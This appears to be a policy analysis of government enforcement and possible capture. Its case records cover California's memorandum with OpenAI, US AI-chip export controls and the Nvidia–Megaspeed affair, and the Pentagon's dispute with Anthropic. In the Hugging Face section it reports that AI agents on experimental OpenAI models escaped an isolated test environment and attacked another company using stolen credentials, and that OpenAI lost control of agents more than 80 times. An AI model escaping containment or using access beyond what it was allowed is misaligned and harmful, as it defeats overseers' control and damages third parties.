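| Company | Its business with OpenAI | Who has an interest in it |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a chip maker | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the memorandum | Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo own shares |
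| Helion Energy, a fusion power company | Talks about buying electricity | Altman owns a stake worth about $1.7 billion |
| Sierra, an AI software company | A "Frontier Partner" of OpenAI | Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is its chief executive |

Altman reportedly holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing. That would be fair if directors had used their positions to win contracts for companies they partly own, but the holdings alone don't prove they did, because the contracts may have been good for OpenAI and the directors may have stayed out of the decisions. The holdings also don't automatically breach the memorandum, which requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors but does not ban outside investments.

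Clause 15 is weak because OpenAI's board can satisfy the clause's wording by classing a director as independent even if he owns shares in a chip supplier. Such a director gains when OpenAI builds faster, which gives him a reason to resist a delay. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

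The report card is less accurate about the safety committee. It says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the committee properly, but no clause does. The closest is clause 13, which requires the company to provide staff and other resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement. If the committee has only a few part-time directors and no staff of its own, the nonprofit could have asked the company for more.

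The report card also criticizes OpenAI for closing four safety teams over about two years, the last just before the July intrusion. The memorandum did not require OpenAI to keep any of them. It also doesn't require the committee to publish its decisions, so the public can't easily tell how often the committee has demanded changes to a model or whether it has ever refused one.

On this evidence, the condition with a number and a date worked best. OpenAI had to add one director within a year and did so, or came very close. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept its broader promises about safety. This fits the earlier prediction that precise conditions work better than vague ones, although appointing a director was also easier than delaying a model.

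### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, by the state's account, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

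OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Through the memorandum's regular meetings with the company's managers, Bonta can learn only what the managers know, a limit that better enforcement could not have fixed.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. The Los Angeles Times says he served a subpoena that month, while IBTimes UK dates one to October. Both may be right, since California later referred to several subpoenas.

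OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. It wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking him to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed in 2024, would have required both.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it had both. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that the company recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these self-reported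 incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The complaint makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, meaning harm or danger to a whole community. Neither claim is for breaking the memorandum, which the complaint's introduction does not mention. The title page does not cite SB 53, although that law had been in force since January.

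According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter that repeats a Politico report and is a weak source, Bonta had already indicated that he was watching whether AI companies obeyed state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. That list does not include charity law, which had given him his leverage in 2025.

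The memorandum would have been difficult to use. Most of its safety clauses set out who may decide and what they must consider, and none requires a secure test environment. To show that the directors breached their duty to put the mission first, Bonta would need evidence of what they knew and why they allowed the tests. He can bring the claims about misleading statements and unsafe testing without that evidence.

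The argument that OpenAI breached clause 18 is stronger. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, OpenAI may also have failed to give his office the "timely information" it promised in clause 18. But the clause ties that duty to the regular meetings, and a subpoena has more legal force, so Bonta had little to gain from invoking the clause.

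The suit also seeks remedies that the memorandum lacks. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000, too little to deter companies of this size. If it instead counted each customer whom a misleading statement reached, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant.

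The suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such a court order might matter more than the money, because it would regulate the testing itself, which the memorandum does not, and the court could punish OpenAI for disobeying it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals, and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The admission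 of more than 80 incidents partly supports his claim of cooperation, since OpenAI must have told the state something the public did not know. His statement does not address the directors' outside holdings.

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Delaware and the other governments

Delaware secured much the same safety commitments as California, and its law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors. Attorney General Jennings would therefore be the natural official to examine whether directors who sit on both boards had neglected the mission. She said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public, but Delaware does not appear to have taken any public step to enforce the commitments.

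This could mean that Delaware is reluctant to act. The state earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there, which may prefer a state that rarely interferes. Jennings could equally be asking questions in private, or she may have concluded that California's laws suited the case better. Delaware's silence is poor evidence for any of these explanations.

Other governments have acted on different complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* describes what seems to have been the first state lawsuit against OpenAI, over harm to children. In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 14 October the FTC formally demanded documents from OpenAI and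 Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards.

Because several governments can punish OpenAI, it is less likely to escape punishment by winning over any one of them. A state where OpenAI has no employees has no jobs to lose by suing. But most of these governments rely on general consumer law, and only California and Delaware negotiated conditions on how OpenAI governs itself. The other governments can't enforce those conditions if California and Delaware don't.

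### Capture, or conditions that were too weak?

Before the suit, a critic could have made a reasonable case that OpenAI had too much influence over Bonta. His office negotiated in private with a company that mattered to the state's budget. It accepted overlapping boards and an independence test that the company applies to itself. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that, a month before the agreement, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about chatbots and children. One member of EyesOnOpenAI told CalMatters that the deal showed a corporation's tremendous influence.

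But the two attorneys general made OpenAI abandon a plan it had announced. Any settlement requires negotiation, and both states risked losing in court if they insisted on full separation. The public record shows one compromise that was better for the public than OpenAI's opening offer, not the pattern that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

The suit makes it even less plausible that Bonta's office has been captured. He has accused one of California's most valuable companies of endangering the public and wants it to give up profits, even though the state's finances have come to rely on the industry.

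The suit leaves parts of the question open. It followed an attack that had already made headlines around the world, so doing nothing would have damaged Bonta's reputation. His office might respond differently to a breach that only OpenAI and a few officials knew about, such as a safety committee that never refused anything. The 2026 suit also can't prove that the 2025 terms were good, because an office can be too generous when it negotiates an agreement and still enforce it strictly a year later.

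He could still show whether he is willing to enforce the memorandum itself. Teri Olle, a member of EyesOnOpenAI quoted by the Economic Security Project, has urged him to revisit it before OpenAI's planned share sale. The sale would restore some of his leverage, because a public dispute over who controls the company could lower the price or delay the offering.

The conditions are harder to defend as protection against harm. They had been in force for about nine months before the attack and did not prevent it. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's culture still put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which the clauses on the mission and the safety committee were meant to prevent. If the state proves this, it will also show that its agreement had little effect on how OpenAI ran its tests.

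This would mainly be a failure of the agreement's design. Bonta could have attended every meeting and enforced every clause without learning that a test environment was insecure, because no clause required OpenAI to have outsiders check the environment or to report when agents escaped. Reuters reports that other AI companies, which had made no such agreement, have also disclosed that agents broke out. No one can know whether OpenAI would have had more incidents without the memorandum. The power to halt a release may have stopped a dangerous model without the public hearing about it, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before there was a release to halt.

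## Case record: United States export conditions on AI chips

US export law sets heavy penalties, unlike California's agreement with OpenAI, which set none. A company that ships controlled AI chips without permission can be fined twice the value of the sale, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to 20 years. If sellers and buyers still ignore the rules, mild penalties are unlikely to be the main reason. In late 2026, several congressional committees were investigating whether the government had stopped enforcing the rules against customers of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and whether Nvidia had a part in that.

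### How an export licence works

To export a controlled product, a seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application on its merits. BIS agents also look for breaches, visiting foreign buyers to check where the products are. BIS can impose fines itself or refer a case to the Justice Department.

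BIS mainly uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have generally needed a licence for export to China.

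BIS can also restrict a particular buyer by adding it to the Entity List. Sellers then need a licence to supply that buyer, and applications usually face a presumption of denial. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department, with officials from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote whom to add.

These powers affect how much compute foreign developers can get. The United States and its allies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, as Lawfare explains, so a Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has few good alternatives. Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025) reports that a group of Democratic senators cited a statement by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that lack of access to these chips was its "single biggest impediment". American developers also have an interest in the licences, because exports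 to China leave fewer chips for them during a shortage.

### Changes since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the early history in its October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The widest controls came in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), days before President Biden left office.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Nvidia designs versions for China with slower links between chips |
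| October 2023 | BIS bases its limits on TPP | Those versions need licences too, so Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| January 2025 | BIS extends controls to most of the world and to some model weights | The Trump administration declines to enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | The administration requires licences for the H20 | Sales to China stop |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20 | Nvidia prepares to resume sales |
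| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the faster H200, with a 25 per cent fee for the government | Chinese companies apply for large orders |
| January 2026 | BIS moves from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for such chips | BIS approves some of the orders |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote use of chips in other countries | Some foreign data centres need new licences |

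The 2025 reversal on the H20 took three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was part of wider talks with China, including deals on rare earths and magnets, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Republican panel chief urges review of Nvidia's plan to sell AI chips* (2025). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that the H20 outperformed anything Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make at scale. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that some former officials worry about bargaining away national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. They point out that earlier administrations refused to negotiate on such terms when China tried.

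The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) attached conditions to sales of chips like the H200. Sales to China must not use factory capacity needed for American customers. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

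The limit on volume is easy to check. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The last condition is much harder to check because the buyer does the screening and American inspectors have little access to Chinese data centres.

Congress had considered a stricter rule, a provision in the annual defence bill that would have made chip companies serve US firms before selling abroad. Nvidia opposed it, and lawmakers removed it despite support from both parties, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). This was at most a lobbying success for Nvidia, and the record doesn't show whether lawmakers dropped the provision because of Nvidia or because the White House preferred to keep control of licensing.

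### How many chips did BIS approve?

On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish licence records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, or about 26 per cent. The headline figure of nearly 900,000 is accurate as a count of approvals.

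The approved chips would have added a large amount of compute to China's supply. They are roughly as fast as the H100 or faster, and there were enough of them to build about 22 clusters like the one in the earlier example, which had 40,000 chips and passed California's compute threshold in 90 days.

But far fewer chips reached China. None had arrived by May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The American conditions may have been too strict for some buyers. China's government also wants its companies to rely less on foreign technology, so it may have discouraged them from buying the chips.

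The release says that the approvals included chips for "Chinese Military Companies like Alibaba and Tencent". It refers to a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to China's armed forces, which is separate from the Entity List and does not itself prohibit exports. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives the approvals for four companies on that list:

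- Tencent, 150,000 chips
- Alibaba, 75,000
- Baidu, 43,000
- BYD, 4,000

Together they account for 31 per cent of the total. But RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) points out that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list in June 2026, after the period the records cover. BIS therefore approved 150,000 chips, or 17 per cent of the total, for a company that was on the list at the time. This is still a lot for one listed company, but the release makes BIS's decisions look more reckless than they were.

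According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application listed the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone else as "low". A rating that never varies can't help BIS decide which applications to examine. The committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales. Nvidia denies knowingly selling to any company that diverted its chips.

### Megaspeed

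Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys chips and rents out their computing power. It split from a Chinese video-game business in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics that repeats a Bloomberg report, says Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. CBS News has reported purchases of up to $13 billion, which may include orders missing from the customs records behind the lower figure. Even $4.6 billion would buy about 115,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 per installed chip.

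The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published a joint statement on their investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after it noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges against Megaspeed and does not mention the Entity List.

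Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave senators his account of the "no sell" decision. He said Nvidia had tried to inspect chips it had shipped to Megaspeed, many of which sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia eventually began to suspect that Megaspeed did not want all the boxes checked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales.

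So Nvidia, which had billions of dollars of business to lose, acted well before a public agency that lost nothing by acting. This is the opposite of what the model of enforcement predicts. It may be partly because Nvidia had received the government's request for records a month earlier and would have looked much worse if it had continued. Nvidia could probably also sell the same chips to someone else, since demand was high.

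Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed covered only Nvidia's own sales. An Entity List entry would have covered every seller of American technology, including companies that build Nvidia chips into servers. Chris McGuire, a former US official who studies Chinese technology, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban. He also asks whether the ban covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International.

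BIS did not list Megaspeed for another 17 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist it for months but that "Commerce has the pen" (RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026)). The other departments could formally have outvoted Commerce, but Commerce runs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it can delay a case without winning a vote. Bessent was defending his own department during a scandal, and his account cannot be checked against the committee's votes and minutes, which are not public.

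BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed, to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. This was about two weeks after the press reported a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

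The personal relationship matters to the official inquiries because Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, the seller, while Alice Huang ran one of its large customers. He has acknowledged the relationship and said that he did not report it to Nvidia's board or the government. US authorities suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in November that investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang says he gave her no sensitive information. The relationship could explain leniency by Nvidia, but it doesn't explain why BIS waited.

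### Super Micro and other prosecutions

The Justice Department has charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. He denies the charges. A former law enforcement official told CBS News that the investigation began at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that its agents would not normally bring in a partner "unless you are really stopped up". But BIS may have made an ordinary referral, since it cannot prosecute crimes itself.

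The joint statement on Megaspeed says that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations into chip smuggling. It also claims that penalties for export violations have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but gives no amounts. A single very large settlement could account for most of that increase, so the ratio doesn't show how many breaches BIS punished. The prosecutions are stronger evidence of enforcement, because they show that the government isn't trying to protect all chip smugglers.

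### Renting chips in another country

An export licence traditionally controls where a chip goes and who receives it. A Chinese developer could therefore train its model over the internet on Nvidia chips rented in a Malaysian data centre, where the seller could lawfully send them. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way. If the reports are right, the two companies may have got much of what the export controls were meant to deny them, without smuggling any chips.

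BIS tried to close this gap on 16 November 2026 with an interim rule that took effect three days later. MeriTalk describes its main parts:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will help a data centre, or several linked ones, provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. What counts is the location of a company's headquarters or of its ultimate parent's.
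- Chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need licences. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
- Data centres and suppliers must examine who owns and controls their customers.
- Computing used only for certain commercial recommendation systems, which choose what to show a customer, is exempt subject to reporting.

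About 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, reach the limit of 12 million. They would take just over a year at 40 per cent of top speed to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. The rule therefore covers customers with far less compute than a frontier developer uses. But the rule depends on what the supplier knows. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, and each supplier might know only about its own 700.

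Data centres that already provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licences. Until then, the rule barely affects the computing they already sell. The rule's effect will also depend on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS's record on the H200 suggests it may grant some.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, although BIS issued it. This is unusual for an export rule and suggests the White House no longer wanted to leave the subject to Commerce alone. But the administration has kept its wider policy of selling chips it considers less sensitive. On the day BIS announced the rule, Trump said selling them was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

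### The alleged obstruction of investigations

The most serious allegation is that dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025 because of Lutnick and Kessler. It comes from four anonymous people with knowledge of the Commerce Department, cited in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. They also said that frustrated investigators then began taking leads to the FBI.

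One source put the number at "50 or 60 investigations" and said officials had cut them down after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Jensen Huang and Teter. Another said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. Lutnick's spokesman called the claim of interference "completely false". Nvidia did not answer CBS News's questions about it.

According to RedState, The New York Times had already reported another contact between Nvidia and the Commerce Department. In August 2025 Teter wrote to Commerce investigators who had declined to meet him, and said Kessler had led him to believe that Nvidia could speak to them. If so, a company whose sales were under investigation had approached the investigators' superior. But Nvidia was also a witness with records the government needed, so it had legitimate reasons to talk to officials.

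The four sources agree about the slowdown, and former officials may have no other safe way to speak. But they may know each other, and an investigator whose case is dropped can easily blame superiors for a decision that rested on weak evidence. The figure of 50 or 60 comes from one person, and nobody has published a list of the cases. Agencies drop many investigations for lack of evidence, so the number alone can't show interference.

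A gap in additions to the Entity List offers some independent support for a slowdown. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added no one since October 2025, a gap of 13 months, and that the government had held off adding DeepSeek and the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT. CBS News's sources put the gap at 18 months, which can't be right if there were additions in October 2025. By either figure, BIS stopped using one of its main tools for more than a year, though the length of the gap doesn't show why.

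Jensen Huang resigned over the affair on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) that Nvidia never knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips to China. He conceded that smugglers get computers with Nvidia chips into China, and blamed a long supply chain that ends with "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

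This was a change from November 2025, when Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he defended this remark as truthful, saying Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. He also said he had known since sometime in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed.

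Lawmakers said that in a closed interview on 1 December, Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance. The next day Teter told them that he was not in charge of it. If both men believed what they said, perhaps nobody at the top of Nvidia thought checking on customers was their job. That would be a serious weakness in a system that relies on sellers to say where their chips will go.

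Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked at the hearing "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang could say little about how Commerce made its decisions. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What the government gains from chip sales

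The government takes a share of the revenue from some of the sales it licenses. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from sales in China of two slower chips, the H20 and the MI308. For the H200, Trump set the share at 25 per cent. If BIS's approvals had led to sales of 879,000 chips at $25,000 each, the government would have received about $5.5 billion. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine whether the government has the authority to take this money.

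A share of revenue gives the government a reason to approve more licences, even for risky buyers, but not to ignore smuggling, since smugglers pay no fee and compete with licensed sales. The government's income from this share must also have been small, because few H200s reached China.

The federal government also took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Intel needs export licences to sell some of its products, so the government has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to license them. The stake's effect on decisions about Nvidia is less clear. Intel competes with Nvidia in some markets, which might make the government stricter with Nvidia, but Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel. The stake is therefore a weak explanation for leniency toward Nvidia's customers.

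Nvidia's size probably matters more. Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market was one reason he supported Huang's return. Huang testified that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A government this worried about one company's shares has reason to avoid publicly accusing the company or its large customers.

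Some reported interests are personal. Press reports in 2025 said that MGX, a fund backed by the United Arab Emirates, had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial to make a $2 billion investment. The families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff have interests in World Liberty. At about the same time, the administration agreed to let the Emirates buy large numbers of advanced American chips. The reporters found no proof that one deal was payment for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The Emirates had other things to offer, including money for American data centres and cooperation in the Middle East.

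Lutnick's family has a reported link to the remote-rental trade. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* repeats a New York Times report about a data centre in Malaysia, due to open in 2027 and supply computing to a large Chinese technology company. The data centre's operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The newspaper also reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions. If both reports are accurate, a looser rule could have benefited a client of his sons' firm, but they don't show that he knew of the project or acted because of it. The November rule will probably require the data centre to get a licence, so BIS may have to decide a case in which the secretary's family has an indirect interest.

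Huang also testified that he gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at the president's estate. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said the "cozy, backscratching" relationship had compromised national security. The gift may have bought access or goodwill, but attributing BIS's decisions to it would require evidence that the officials who made them changed course as a result.

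### Is this capture?

An open policy choice best explains the licences. Trump announced the H200 sales himself, and his administration argued that they would help the United States stay ahead in AI. In Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*, Mast summed up the strategy, which Kessler had explained to him privately, as "Dominate". Supporters of sales also argue that a total ban pushes China to develop its own chips faster. Mast changed his mind within weeks and sponsored a bill to restrict such exports, so even allies of the administration disagreed about what served the public interest.

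Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said the H200 decision "reeks of corruption" because Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for it for months. The lobbying fits part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but the president is an elected official who openly wants to sell chips and has said why, so he may not have needed much persuading.

However, a policy of openly licensing sales does not explain dropping smuggling cases. The January 2026 rule limits sales volumes and requires checks on buyers, and smuggling gets around both. If officials closed good cases to please Nvidia, that would be close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

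There are at least four other explanations for the handling of Megaspeed and similar cases. One is that Megaspeed did nothing illegal. It could lawfully buy many of its chips in Singapore or Malaysia and rent them to Chinese customers, at least if it was not Chinese-owned. But BIS can list a company because of risk alone, and it did so in November without alleging a breach. A lack of proof would therefore better explain why prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed than why BIS waited to list it.

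Another possible explanation is that BIS held back because of the criminal investigation. According to RedState, The New York Times reported that the Justice Department had asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Prosecutors often do this to avoid alerting a suspect or damaging evidence. But by then agents had visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, so the company knew it was under suspicion. BIS also listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still under way. A handover could justify a delay of a few months more easily than one of 17 months.

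Diplomacy may explain more. Commerce stopped adding companies to the Entity List around the time Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a trade truce in late 2025. If the administration was avoiding anything that might upset the truce, it would have spared Megaspeed, DeepSeek and CXMT whatever Nvidia wanted. But the truce can't explain the first months after the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed, because BIS was still adding other companies to the list that October.

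The last explanation is ordinary weakness, since BIS may be too small to follow chips through resellers in several countries. Its problems began before Trump returned to office. Baker McKenzie's *US President Set to Sign Export Control Transparency Act into Law* describes a 2023 review by House Republicans that found BIS too lax about technology exports to China and too ready to put business arguments ahead of security. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business, so it has a conflict of interest much like the one at the Minerals Management Service. But lack of staff is a poor explanation if BIS had already opened 50 or 60 cases and its leaders then told agents to stop.

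The public record shows long delays, frequent reported contact with Nvidia and several conflicts of interest. That is enough for a serious inquiry under Shapiro's looser test, but it does not prove capture, because the record lacks evidence that Nvidia's requests caused officials to drop cases they would otherwise have pursued.

Congress could look for that evidence in BIS's files. Investigators could list the Nvidia-related cases, find out who closed each one and when, and compare the dates with records of calls and meetings. They could also compare these cases with BIS's investigations of other products in 2025. If cases about aircraft parts or machine tools moved at their usual speed while cases about Nvidia chips stopped, a staff shortage or general slowdown would not explain the difference.

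## Case record: the Pentagon's contract terms and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Within days of the refusal, in early 2026, the government punished Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. The government used its leverage to remove a developer's own restrictions, whereas governments in the earlier cases set conditions to restrain companies.

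### What Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by Judge Rita Lin (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

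That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended those two by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which made the clause a condition of selling AI to the department.

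The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the argument was mostly about who would decide whether to allow those uses if the Pentagon's intention changed.

Anthropic's limits were also conditions, set by a supplier for its customer, and Anthropic had almost no way to enforce them. It could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and it could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so the chance of detection in the compliance inequality was close to zero. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak, a court case or an inquiry in Congress. Even so, a written limit would have given officials inside the department a reason to object, and the department would have had to break or renegotiate the contract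 if it changed its mind.

### The deadline and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

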